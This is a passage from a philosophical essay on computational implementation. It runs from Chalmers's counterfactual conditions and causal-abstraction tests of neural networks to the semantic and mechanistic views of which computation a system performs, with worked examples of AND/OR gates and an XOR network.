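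Putnam had already answered a similar objection, that the rock might have gone into *b* even if it had not been in *a*. He replied that claims about what would have happened depend on how similar one possible world is to another, which is vaguer than the notion of implementation they are supposed to clarify. Chalmers's condition requires a regularity that holds in all or most circumstances, as the law of gravity does, so it does not involve comparing possible worlds.

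### A clock, a dial and a record of inputs

Chalmers then showed that his condition is easy to meet if the automaton has no inputs. Suppose the rock has a clock, which goes through a fixed series of states regardless of its surroundings, and a dial, which stays in whatever position someone sets. With the dial at 1, let the clock's first four ticks count as states A, B, A and B. With the dial at 2, let them count as D, A, B and A. The dial was in fact at 1 throughout, but if someone had set it to 2, the system would have gone from D to A, as the rule requires. The clock has to run for ever, because a last tick would have no successor.

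Every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers responded that such automata have too little structure to describe a mind, because their states form lines that end in loops, with no branches.

An automaton's next state can depend on its input, so a clock that ticks the same way for every input can't track it. But suppose we add a record that is in a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. If we map each state of the record to the state the automaton would have reached after those inputs, all the required conditionals are true. Chalmers gives the example of a device that simply outputs 0 for every number and a machine that first works out whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. With a record and a dial added, the simple device implements the prime-testing machine.

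He found this result counterintuitive, and it would be a serious problem for the puzzle about pairs. A network that gave the right answers, kept a log of its inputs and had a dial would implement all three rival algorithms if we wrote them as automata of this kind. The counterfactual condition must therefore be combined with a richer description of the states.

### States with separate parts

In the automata discussed so far, states have no internal structure. Chalmers replaced them with combinatorial state automata, in which a state is a list of values, like the symbols on the squares of a Turing machine's tape. For each item in the list, a rule gives the next value, which can depend on the whole list and on the inputs. To implement such an automaton, a system must have a distinct physical region for each item. The rules must also hold for every combination of values, including combinations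 that never occur.

Consider a two-digit automaton that counts 00, 01, 10, 11 and then starts again. We can try to find it in the rock by using the rock's left half for the first digit and its right half for the second.

| Minute | Left half | Right half | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *l*₁, counts as 0 | *r*₁, counts as 0 | 00 |
| 2 | *l*₂, counts as 0 | *r*₂, counts as 1 | 01 |
| 3 | *l*₃, counts as 1 | *r*₃, counts as 0 | 10 |
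| 4 | *l*₄, counts as 1 | *r*₄, counts as 1 | 11 |

The actual run fits the rule. But suppose the left half had been in *l*₂ while the right half was in *r*₁. This combination counts as 00, so the next count should be 01 and the left half should stay at 0. In the actual run, the left half went from *l*₂ to *l*₃, which counts as 1. If the two halves barely affect each other, it would have done the same with the right half in *r*₁, and the rule would have failed. The four states of each half make sixteen combinations, of which only four occurred, and the rule would have to hold for the other twelve as well.

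The number of conditions a physical system must meet to implement an automaton grows quickly with the automaton's number of parts. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) considers an automaton with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible values. The automaton has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and a physical system that implements it must respond correctly in every one. Chalmers estimates the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would do so at less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

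### Many computations at once

Under this condition, a system can still implement more than one computation. A desktop computer can run a text editor and a clock program at the same time, along with parts of each, and every object implements a one-state automaton. Chalmers accepts that there is "no canonical mapping" from an object to *the* computation it performs. He allows that implementation is interest-relative to a very limited extent, since people choose which of a system's computations to talk about.

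Chalmers thinks it is harmless that one system implements many computations, because most systems do not implement any given complex computation. Whether a computer is running a text editor is an objective matter, even if the person using it cares only about the clock. Chalmers wanted an account of implementation that could support a theory of the mind. If having a mind depends on implementing a certain kind of automaton, it doesn't matter that the brain implements many simpler ones too.

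On this account, the gate G also implements both AND and OR, because Chalmers's definition does not depend on what a high voltage means. He left meaning out deliberately because he thought nobody understood it well enough to use it as a foundation. Unlike Searle, he takes the syntax of a computation to be a pattern of transitions, and a system either has causal relations with that pattern or lacks them.

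Researchers who study networks need more from the causal test than Chalmers did. The claim that a network compares both pairs is meant to rule out the rival algorithm that stores the first object. But a network might implement only a small fraction of all possible computations and still implement both of these. Chalmers's concession is harmless here only if the causal test distinguishes between the particular algorithms in dispute.

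Chalmers's requirement that each part of the automaton have its own region is also hard for networks to meet. In the small AND network, each input was spread over both units, so neither input had its own region. Chalmers saw that the requirement might be too strict, because a computer with virtual memory can store a variable's value in different places at different times. But he could not simply drop it, because if any mapping from the system's total state could define a part, an automaton with parts would be no harder to implement than one without. He suggested a two-stage definition in which the system implements one automaton region by region, and a purely mathematical relation connects that automaton to another.

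Chalmers also found that the requirement admits some systems it shouldn't. One example is a system in which every part records the whole previous state of every part. A mapping can make such a system fit any automaton with the same number of parts and the right inputs and outputs. No real object could work this way for long, because a system with three parts would grow to about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its size within 100 steps. Chalmers still wanted to exclude such systems, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he didn't work out what "uniform" should mean.

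### Interventions at two levels

Geiger, Harding and Icard share Chalmers's view that implementation is a matter of mirroring causal structure. They state it in terms of causal models, which researchers in statistics and computer science use to predict the effects of interventions. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable that sets its value based on the values of others. Running the model means working through the mechanisms from the inputs to the output.

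The algorithm for the puzzle about pairs is a causal model, *M*, with seven variables. The inputs *A*₁, *A*₂, *A*₃ and *A*₄ are each 0 or 1. *B*₁ is 1 if *A*₁ and *A*₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise. The same rule determines *B*₂ from *A*₃ and *A*₄, and the output *C* from *B*₁ and *B*₂. The simplest kind of intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. For example, holding *B*₂ at 1 makes the rest of the model behave as if the second pair matched, whatever *A*₃ and *A*₄ are. More complex interventions replace a mechanism with a different function.

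Suppose that *L* is a detailed causal model, such as a neural network, and *H* is a simple one, such as *M*. To compare them, we need a map τ from the values of *L*'s variables to the values of *H*'s variables, and a map ω from interventions on *L* to interventions on *H*. The simple model is faithful to the detailed one if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left side, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the resulting values into the algorithm's terms. On the right side, we translate the intervention first, apply it to the algorithm and run the algorithm. The equation requires both routes to give the same result. This is a version of Chalmers's requirement about runs that did not happen, extended to changes that an experimenter makes during a run.

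In a constructive abstraction, each variable in the algorithm corresponds to its own cluster of variables in the network, no two clusters overlap, and a function translates the values in each cluster. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that any such correspondence breaks down into three operations: ignoring some variables, merging others into clusters, and merging values that the simpler model does not distinguish. The equation restricts which values we may merge. If two values have different effects on a variable we keep, a model that merges them cannot predict that variable.

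### A network that contains the algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard's hand-built network for the puzzle has thirteen variables: four inputs, two rows of four units, and an output. ReLU is the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. The first row consists of the subtracting units described earlier:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

*h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄)

*h*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃)

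At most one of *h*₁ and *h*₂ can be positive, so their sum is the size of the difference between the first two inputs. The next row compares the sizes of the two differences and also passes them on:

*k*₁ = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

*k*₂ = ReLU(*h*₃ + *h*₄ − *h*₁ − *h*₂)

*k*₃ = *h*₁ + *h*₂

*k*₄ = *h*₃ + *h*₄

The output is *k*₁ + *k*₂ − 0.99*k*₃ − 0.99*k*₄, and a result of zero or less means "yes, the items match in both pairs or in neither".

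| Input | *h*₁ to *h*₄ | *k*₁ to *k*₄ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | yes |

A final ReLU turns −1.98 into 0, so the answer is still "yes". The minus signs are essential because with +0.99 in both places, the last input would give 1.98 and the network would wrongly answer "no".

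To find *M* in this network, we match *B*₁ with the cluster *h*₁ and *h*₂, and *B*₂ with the cluster *h*₃ and *h*₄. As before, equal activations count as "same". We ignore *k*₁ to *k*₄ because they match nothing in *M*. For the input 1, 1, 1, 0, the answer is "no". If we replace the values of *h*₁ and *h*₂ with those from an input that begins 1, 0, the output becomes −1.98 and the answer changes to "yes". *M* gives the same result when *B*₁ changes to "different", because both pairs then differ. If we take the values from an input that begins 0, 1, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are 0 and 1 instead of 1 and 0, but the answer is still "yes". The later units respond in the same way to both kinds of difference, which justifies grouping the two kinds together.

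The match does not extend to every value we could force on the units. Suppose the second pair matches and we set *h*₁ and *h*₂ both to 1. Because they are equal, they should count as "same", and *M* would output "yes". But the next row adds them to get 2, and the network outputs 0.02, which means "no". No input can produce this state, because *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁ cannot both be positive. The definition therefore allows the maps to omit such states, and the test covers only values that some input produces. Chalmers made a similar allowance for states that a system cannot reach from its starting point.

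### Rotating a trained network

A trained network rarely has such clusters, because training tends to spread each piece of information over many units that also carry other information. In the network that learned the puzzle from examples, the researchers found no clusters of units that matched *B*₁ and *B*₂. The algorithm appeared only after they rotated the activations, as in the AND network.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues found the rotation with a method called distributed alignment search. They ran the network on one input, rotated the activations in a hidden layer, and replaced some of the rotated values with those from another input. They then rotated the activations back and let the network finish. An automatic procedure gradually adjusted the rotation to bring the network's answers closer to those the algorithm would give after the same swap. Interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion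 of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree, reached 100 per cent.

Even with a perfect score, researchers may not know which variable they have found. The same team trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". They again reached 100 per cent, with an algorithm whose intermediate variable recorded whether one word entails the other. On closer examination, the apparent record of entailment consisted of two separate records, one for the identity of each word. The comparisons in the puzzle network did not break down into records of individual objects, so the researchers were willing to say that it had learned the relations themselves.

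Geiger, Harding and Icard build this recoding into their definition of implementation. A translation is a reversible recoding of a system's variables, such as a rotation, so it loses no information. Under their definition, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system from a permitted class *C*. They call this relation abstraction-under-translation. It resembles the second stage that Chalmers suggested, and it does not require each variable to have its own region in the original system.

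The definition relates two causal models. Anyone who says that a brain implements *M* must first describe the brain as a causal model, and neuroscientists may disagree about how to do that. For an artificial network, the weights and the rules for the units already provide a causal model.

### A circuit with no variable for the second pair

Some translations change much more than a rotation does. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit, *M*\*, which gives the same answers as *M*. Its variable *D*₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, like *B*₁. But *D*₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs, and the output *C* copies *D*₂, so no variable records whether the second pair matches.

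We can recover that information by checking whether *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal.

| Input | *D*₁ | *D*₂ | *C* | Are *D*₁ and *D*₂ equal? | Does the second pair match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no | no |

The translation keeps *D*₁ as *B*₁ and replaces *D*₂ with a variable that is 1 when *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal. It is reversible and yields exactly *M*. If *C* includes this translation, *M*\* implements *M*.

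But the interventions it requires are strange. Overwriting *D*₁ alone never affects the answer, because the output depends only on *D*₂. To make *M*\* behave as if the first pair matched, we have to set *D*₁ to 1 and give *D*₂ a new mechanism that checks only whether *A*₃ and *A*₄ are equal. If we want it to behave as if the first pair differed, we have to set *D*₁ to 0 and make the new mechanism check whether *A*₃ and *A*₄ are unequal.

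A swap shows whether the circuit or the translation computes the answer. With the input 1, 1, 1, 0, *D*₁ is 1 and *D*₂ is 0, which translate into "first pair same, second pair different". If we change "same" to "different", both pairs differ, so *M* would answer "yes". Translating back into the circuit's variables sets *D*₁ to 0 and *D*₂ to 1. The circuit then outputs the right answer just by copying the 1, because the translation has already computed it. When we swap an input in the AND network, by contrast, rotating back gives two activations that the network still has to add together and compare with 1.8.

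### Which translations to permit

Whether *M*\* implements *M* therefore depends on which translations *C* contains. If *C* contains only linear translations, which multiply values by fixed numbers and add the results, *M*\* doesn't implement *M*, because no such sum is 1 when *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal and 0 when they aren't. If *C* contains every reversible recoding, *M*\* does implement *M*, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem then applies, and under its assumptions every network implements every algorithm that solves the same task.

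Many researchers who study networks use only linear translations, partly because a network's next layer starts by multiplying and adding activations and so can easily use information in a linear form. But Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store the symbols in a way no linear translation reveals. A rule that allowed only linear translations would imply that those networks lack variables they appear to use.

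The three authors are inclined to accept the permissive definition. Someone who has a translation can control the system exactly as the algorithm predicts, and can change one variable while leaving the others alone. They think the reluctance to say that *M*\* implements *M* comes from ideas about good explanation, such as the idea that an explanation should help us predict responses to unfamiliar inputs. They also think the translations we should permit may differ between brains and artificial networks, and from one task to another.

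For any given class of translations, whether an algorithm fits a network depends on the network's weights, so the claim that a network implements *M* under linear translations is not observer-relative. The permissive definition also avoids relativity to observers. But Chalmers could regard multiple computations as harmless because most systems fail to implement any given complex one, and this defence fails if every suitable network implements every algorithm for its task. An explanation that names one algorithm must then rely on something other than implementation to favour it over its rivals.

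## The view that meaning fixes the computation

If several algorithms fit a network's causal structure, the meaning of the network's states might determine which one it runs. Philosophers call this the semantic view of computation. On this view, which computation a system performs depends partly on the content of its states, or what those states represent. For example, a voltage in a calculator might represent the number one, and the firing of a neuron might represent an edge in the visual field.

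The philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote that there is "no computation without representation", but he used representation only to distinguish computers from things like the solar system. He classified computations by their syntax. Oron Shagrir makes the stronger claim that content also distinguishes one computation from another.

### Shagrir's master argument

In 2001, Shagrir, in *Content, Computation and Externalism*, greatly expanded and corrected an argument that he had published two years earlier. He answered critics of the new version in *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018), where he called it the master argument. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, gives it four premises:

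1. A physical system can implement several automata at once.
2. When we classify the system by its computation, we may count one automaton in one context and a different one in another.
3. Something must therefore determine which automaton counts in a given context.
4. At least part of what determines it is the content of the system's states.

He concludes that the individuation of computation takes content into account.

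His main example is a gate with three voltage ranges. Its output is high (7–10 V) if both inputs are high, low (0–3 V) if both are low, and middle (4–6 V) otherwise. The rows below give one input, the columns the other, and the cells the output.

| | high | middle | low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **high** | high | middle | middle |
| **middle** | middle | middle | middle |
| **low** | middle | middle | low |

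If we group middle with low and let high stand for 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If we group middle with high and let the combined range stand for 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the device is an OR gate. Both descriptions fit the same voltages at the same time, for every pair of inputs. Putnam's mapping for the rock failed Chalmers's conditions, but this gate meets them under either grouping.

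We can build an adder by feeding the same two inputs to this gate and to the three-range device described earlier, which computes either XOR or OR. If we group middle with low, the pair works as AND and XOR and adds two binary digits. The AND gate gives the left digit of the sum and the XOR gate gives the right, so 1 and 1 give 10, which is two in binary. If we group middle with high, the pair works as two OR gates, and 1 and 1 give 11.

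Regrouping can also change the values in a run without changing the function. Shagrir describes another gate, whose output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and middle otherwise. It computes AND under either grouping. But when both inputs are middle, the run is 0 AND 0 giving 0 under one grouping, and 1 AND 1 giving 1 under the other. A researcher could therefore know that part of a network computes AND and still be unsure which value it holds on a particular run.

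### Whether we have to choose one automaton

Premise 2 is harder to defend than premise 1. Suppose one machine adds numbers with the pair of three-range gates, and another with ordinary gates that have only two ranges. Shagrir thinks we would surely say that the two machines perform the same computation, even though only the first also implements two OR gates. If we counted every automaton that each machine implements, we would have to say that their computations differ. Similarly, one person's visual system might contain a neuron with three levels of firing where another person's has two, and a theory of vision that counted every automaton could not give both people the same description.

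Chalmers could accept all this without choosing between automata. On his account both machines implement the adder, so they share a computation, and one of them performs another computation as well. Shagrir considers a similar objection, that a piece of wood and a piece of metal can have the same temperature even if nothing singles out temperature from their other properties. He replies that computation is different, because we might classify a machine as a pair of OR gates even though it also implements the adder. But this seems to assume that a machine used as two OR gates is not also an adder, which Chalmers would deny. Premise 2 is safer as a claim about explanation. When scientists explain how a machine adds, they cite the adder and ignore the OR gates.

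### From context to content

Shagrir argues for premise 4 mainly by elimination. The voltages can't determine the grouping, because they are the same under every grouping. The parts that carry signals into and out of the system can't determine it either, since we could replace them with different parts that deliver the same signals without changing the computation. The remaining candidate is what the states represent. Suppose the three-range gate belongs to a sensor that tells apples from oranges. If low and middle voltages both represent apples and high ones represent oranges, the gate computes AND. If middle voltages represent oranges instead, it computes OR.

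Critics dispute this step for different reasons. Piccinini thinks a system's wider functions can select the automaton without appealing to meaning, while Egan argues in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the relevant outside facts are causal. Dewhurst, in *Individuation Without Representation*, holds that we can individuate the digits without representation.

Shagrir thinks meaning affects what the gate computes only by determining which voltages share a content and which have different contents. If low and middle voltages came to represent green things and high voltages red things, the gate would still compute AND. He disagrees with Tyler Burge, who holds that specific contents such as "green" also matter, and with Egan, who holds that content never affects which computation a system performs.

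This rule settles how to group states but helps much less with how to label them. In the two-range gate G, the AND and OR readings group the voltages in the same way and differ only in which range means True. Shagrir says that a calculator's computation would not change if its 0 and 1 came to mean "apple" and "orange". If exchanging the meanings of the two ranges in G makes no difference either, then AND and OR are two names for one computation in that gate. He could avoid this result by appealing to the mathematical relations among the things represented, which he also counts as part of content. Zero and one, unlike apples and oranges, play different roles in arithmetic.

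### Sprevak's and Rescorla's versions

Mark Sprevak argued in *Computation, individuation, and the received view on representation* (2010) that all computation must involve representational content, which may be of any type. According to Dewhurst, who quotes him, Sprevak means by representation only "a basic notion of aboutness or reference" and wants to avoid any content that would require a thinking agent. He argues that two gates like G could be physically alike, yet one could compute AND and the other OR, and concludes that the difference must lie in what their voltages represent. His case therefore concerns labelling, which Shagrir's rule about shared content leaves open.

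Michael Rescorla thinks content matters to only some computations. His example of one that needs no content is a simple vending machine. It accepts 5 or 10 cents, has three internal states, and responds with nothing, a Coke, or a Coke and 5 cents in change. We could say that one of its states represents that the customer owes another 5 cents, but the machine would follow its rules just as well if no state represented anything.

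Shagrir agrees that the machine implements the automaton whether or not its states mean anything, but he denies that it computes. He points out that almost every physical system implements some simple automaton, and we don't call stomachs computers. This protects the semantic view by using "compute" more narrowly than Rescorla does. But the states the machine went through are enough for a mechanic to explain why it kept a customer's money. If researchers want the same kind of explanation of a network, they may need only what Shagrir calls implementation, however we define "compute".

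Rescorla argued in *Against Structuralist Theories of Computational Implementation* (2013) that some computations require meaning, and that no pattern of causes and effects is enough for them. He also thinks that a system's social environment can matter. For example, a machine that prints 6 when someone types 12 has halved twelve if the people around it write numbers in base ten. If they use base eight, 12 stands for ten, so the machine has not halved it, even though it works in the same way.

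Rescorla (2016), in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, gives a general account on which some computations require representation and others don't. A system implements a computational model if the model accurately describes it, which means that the system reliably moves between computational states as the model's instructions require. The system must therefore represent numbers if the instructions mention numbers, but it doesn't need to represent anything if they mention only states and transitions, as in the vending machine.

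Rescorla's account helps separate claims about networks that depend on content from claims that don't. Researchers can say that the puzzle network checks whether its first two inputs are equal without knowing whether the inputs stand for faces or coloured shapes. But to say that a language model works out whether "dog" entails "mammal", they have to assume that its states are related to the meanings of those words.

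### Whether the semantic view makes computation observer-relative

Piccinini objects that the semantic view threatens the objectivity of computation. It seems to be an objective fact that a laptop is computing, but the contents of its states appear to come from an observer, a designer or a user. If those contents help determine what the laptop computes, that fact no longer looks objective.

Shagrir had already denied in 2001 that his argument leads to observer-relativity. He imagined a part of the visual system that extracts depth from the differences between the two eyes' images, and a part with the same physical structure in some remote creature that extracts properties of sounds. An observer can choose whether to study how the first part extracts depth, but this choice doesn't affect whether it does. Anyone who wants to explain how it extracts depth has to use the automaton that underlies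 that task.

This answer works if something other than the observer makes it true that the states represent depth. Shagrir doesn't commit to one theory of content and thinks different systems may get their content in different ways. Whether his view makes a system's computation observer-relative depends on how that system gets its content.

**Users may give states their content.** Shagrir thinks this is at least partly true of laptops. He still regards a laptop's computation as partly objective, because which automata it implements does not depend on anyone's interpretation. He also mentions Coelho Mollo's distinction between users and observers. Something can depend on its users' minds without being up to an outside observer. If two people play chess with a bottle cap as a bishop, a spectator who takes the cap for a knight is wrong. A researcher studying a calculator could likewise be wrong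 about what its digits mean. But the users could not be wrong when they first adopted a convention, so for them the assignment is as free as Searle thought. The larger problem for networks is that users interpret inputs and outputs but usually don't know what the inner states are. If all content came from users, most of the intermediate variables in an algorithmic explanation would have no content.

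**Natural relations may fix content.** Fred Dretske started from information, meaning a reliable connection between a state and a condition in the world. Information is not enough for representation, because it does not allow for error. Suppose a person's "cow" state occurs in bad light when a horse is in the field. For Dretske, the state carries the information that a horse is there, but it misrepresents the horse as a cow. To misrepresent something, a state must have a purpose that it can fail to fulfil, and Dretske thought learning could supply one in natural systems. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) applies a similar distinction to systems that learn. A state can share a great deal of information with something in the environment without representing it.

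Nicholas Shea also bases content on what a system does with its states. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) illustrates his view with Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of a person, created by accident. Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first. They could acquire it once he had interacted with his surroundings, learned from feedback and developed stable patterns of success and failure. In *Naturalising Representational Content*, Shea also argues that facts outside the system help determine what counts as a vehicle of content, which fits Shagrir's claim that content determines how to group physical states.

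If either account is right, the semantic view does not make computation observer-relative, since a state's history and use would determine whether an assignment of content was correct. But researchers could not always determine the computation from the weights. Suppose someone generated a network's weights at random and they happened to match a trained network's exactly. On a view like Shea's, the random network's states would have no settled content until the network had a suitable history, so on the semantic view the two networks might not perform the same computation. Most researchers would probably find this strange, because every experiment would give the same result on both networks.

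**Perhaps nothing fixes content.** Fresco and colleagues point out that a semantic solution to indeterminacy needs a theory of representation, and that philosophers have not agreed on one. Some states may also lack content whatever theory we adopt. Shagrir says that when a system's internal states have no content, its computational identity is "truly" indeterminate. Such indeterminacy is different from observer-relativity. If it is indeterminate whether a gate computes AND or OR, an observer who calls it an AND gate has not made it one, but has only picked a convenient description.

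### Relabelling a network trained on XOR

To see how much depends on these accounts, suppose that training on XOR produces a small network with two inner units, *u* and *v*, whose activations are always close to 1 (high) or 0 (low). Unit *u* is high when the inputs add up to more than 0.5, and *v* when they add up to more than 1.5. The output is high when *u* − *v* is greater than 0.5.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | *u* | *v* | Output |
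|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | low | low |
| low | high | high | low | high |
| high | low | high | low | high |
| high | high | high | high | low |

If high counts as True, *u* computes OR and *v* computes AND. The output is True when *u* is True and *v* is False, so the network computes XOR. If high counts as False, the same weights compute XNOR, which is True when the inputs agree. Unit *u* now computes AND, *v* computes OR, and the output is True when *u* is True or *v* is False.

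The training data can't determine which description is right. Suppose the file contains lines such as "0, 1, answer 1" and "1, 1, answer 0". Someone who took 0 to mean True would call the same file a list of XNOR examples, and training on it would produce the same weights. To say that the developers trained the network on XOR, we have to consider what they meant by the data or what they wanted the network for.

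If the developers' convention fixes the content, the network computes XOR, because they used 1 for True. But their convention covered only the inputs and answers in the training file, and it isn't clear that it extends to *u*, which they may never have looked at. If *u* has no content, Shagrir's remark seems to apply to it, and there is no fact about whether *u* computes OR or AND.

Suppose that the network controls the lamp on a staircase, with a switch at the top and another at the bottom. An input is high when its switch is up, and a high output turns the lamp on. Unit *u* is then high when at least one switch is up, and low when both are down. It computes OR if high is read as True and AND if low is, but both descriptions report the same dependence on the switches. Once the states have a definite relation to things outside the network, the choice between OR and AND does not change what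 anyone would predict about the lamp, even if someone intervened on *u*.

Grouping is different because if *u* sometimes took a middle value that turned the lamp on dimly, we would have to decide whether to count it as high or low, and that choice could change which function fits the network.

### Tokens and the inner states of a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its inputs and outputs are connected to the world much more firmly than the 0s and 1s of the XOR file. A separate program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a number. The network turns these numbers into activations, passes them through its layers and produces a score for every token that could come next. The tokenizer then turns the number of the selected token back into text.

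This prevents the kind of relabelling that was possible for XOR. Suppose someone proposed that the token number for "yes" stands for "no", and vice versa. The proposal would be false of the system as people use it, because the tokenizer sends the network that number when a person types "yes". Swapping the two entries in the tokenizer would change what the model received and what it printed. The connection between numbers and strings of letters is therefore not observer-relative, although people chose the numbers.

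The tokenizer does not determine what the strings mean. Training on human text might help, because people's use of words depends on the world. They write "rain" more often when describing wet weather, so the statistics of text carry some indirect information about weather. By Dretske's standard, this is not yet representation, because the model's inner states also need a function. Initial training rewards a language model for predicting the next token. A state that is active in passages about rain might have the function of tracking rain, or of tracking that words like "umbrella" are likely to follow. Developers usually then train the model with feedback on its answers. Where that feedback depends on whether an answer is true, a view like Shea's gives a better case that the model's states have content about the world.

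We could know what every token means and still not know what the inner states mean. In the experiment on pairs such as "dog" and "mammal", Geiger and colleagues knew what the words and the model's answers meant, but they had to examine the inner state closely to learn that it recorded the two words rather than the entailment between them.

Relations among the inner states might narrow the possibilities. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025), which is mainly about conscious experience, hypothesizes that a system's internal relations can fix what its states represent without an outside interpreter. The XOR network is too symmetrical for this to work completely. If we swap high and low on both inputs, and swap the roles of *u* and *v* while reversing their values, the pattern of relations and the outputs stay the same. Nothing inside the network could therefore show which input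 state means "up". A language model probably has far fewer such symmetries, because it has many thousands of tokens with very uneven relations among them. Its internal relations might rule out most interpretations of its states, but only interpretations that someone had already proposed.

The view also risks circularity. Piccinini pointed out that one can't explain content in terms of computation and also explain computation in terms of content, unless one of the accounts has independent support. Shagrir accepts a version of this point and denies that a state's content is just its role in the system's internal computation. The problem is serious for inner states, because the obvious reason to say that a state means "the first pair matches" is that the network uses it that way.

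Geiger and colleagues avoid the circle by assuming that the inputs and outputs already have content and then asking what gives the inner states theirs. They require, among other conditions, that a state carry information about whatever it represents. But the three algorithms for the puzzle about pairs share the same inputs and outputs, so the assumed content can't decide between them. To choose between them, researchers have to find out what information the inner states carry and how later layers use it, which they can do only by studying the network's causal structure. The semantic view of inner states therefore depends on the same evidence as the causal view it was supposed to supplement.

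## The view that function or mechanism fixes the computation without meaning

Researchers can find out what an inner state of a network does without a theory of what that state means. Several philosophers think this is enough to say which computation a system performs. They appeal to what the system is for, how its parts work together, or how it affects its surroundings. The AND/OR gate is a difficult case for them because they must either find something other than meaning that makes it an AND gate rather than an OR gate, or explain why nothing needs to.

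### Piccinini's mechanistic account

In *Physical Computation* (2015), Gualtiero Piccinini defines a computing system as a mechanism "whose teleological function is performing a physical computation" (quoted in the *Review of Physical Computation*). A mechanism consists of parts whose activities and organisation together produce a phenomenon, as the chambers and valves of a heart move blood. A physical computation is the manipulation of medium-independent vehicles according to a rule.

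In *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, Fuentes explains medium independence with one of Piccinini's examples. We can build a mousetrap from springs, from a laser detector that drops a cage, or from a piece of cloth over a hole, but it must always catch a mouse. A device that takes two numbers *x* and *y* and returns *x* to the power *y* can work on voltages, water pressures or anything else with enough distinguishable states. Only the second device is medium-independent, because neither its parts nor the things it operates on have to be made of any particular material.

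A teleological function is what something is for. In Piccinini's 2020 version, things of a certain type have the function *F* if and only if *F* is one of their causal roles and performing it regularly contributes to a goal of organisms. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping helps the animal survive, so a heart malfunctions if it pumps badly but not if it is quiet. In the same way, a calculator that prints the wrong sum miscomputes. Planetary systems and digestion don't compute on this account because neither has the function of computing, even though we can model both on a computer.

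Shagrir reports that Piccinini accepts two premises of the semantic argument, that the gate implements more than one automaton and that something outside the gate determines which one explains its behaviour. Piccinini denies that this outside factor has to be meaning. In 2008 and 2015 he appealed instead to the gate's causal connections with its immediate surroundings. *Long-arm functional individuation of computation* (Fresco, 2021) gives the example of a gate whose output moves an arm only when both inputs are high. AND then describes what the gate contributes to the movement. For animals, Piccinini thinks we never need to look beyond sensory receptors and muscle fibres.

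Shagrir replies with his example of a gate that has three voltage ranges and computes AND or OR depending on how we group them. He supposes that the arm also has three kinds of movement.

| Gate's output | What the arm does | Value if only large movements count | Value if any movement counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | large movement | 1 | 1 |
| middle | medium movement | 0 | 1 |
| low | no movement | 0 | 0 |

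The gate computes AND if only large arm movements count, and OR if any movement counts. The arm's movements therefore can't determine how to group the voltages, because we would also have to decide how to group the movements. Considering the effects of those movements may not help either, since large movements might reach apples that medium ones miss, but medium movements might reach small apples.

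Shagrir also describes a gate that counts as performing different computations depending on whether we go by function or by meaning. Its middle and high outputs represent oranges and its low ones represent apples, but it moves an arm only when its output is high. Describing it as an OR gate explains how it sorts fruit, and describing it as an AND gate explains how it controls the arm. Shagrir thinks we should go by meaning, because scientists use computational explanations for tasks they describe in terms of content, such as detecting edges in an image. But his example doesn't force us to choose, because the gate contributes to two tasks and we can explain each with a different true description.

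*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) applies the mechanistic approach to neural networks. Researchers break a network's behaviour down into smaller tasks, locate the parts that perform them, and show how those parts together produce the behaviour. On this approach, the puzzle network compares pairs if one of its components contributes to the right answers by registering whether the first pair matches. Two networks run the same algorithm if their components make the same contributions and are organised in the same way.

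Function alone could not determine which of the three algorithms for the puzzle the network runs, because each gives the right answers and so serves the same goal. That depends on the network's internal mechanism, which an observer can get wrong. But on Piccinini's definition, a network has a function only if it contributes to somebody's goals, presumably those of its developers or users. (Training is another possible source of function.) His definition makes the network's task depend on people, though not on whoever is studying it.

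### Matching the information in physical and computational states

Piccinini has since developed a stricter account of implementation with Neal Anderson in their book *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation* calls it the robust mapping account. Its main condition is physical-computational equivalence, which requires that as a system changes, its physical states carry the same information about the computation as the computational states they map onto, "neither more nor less".

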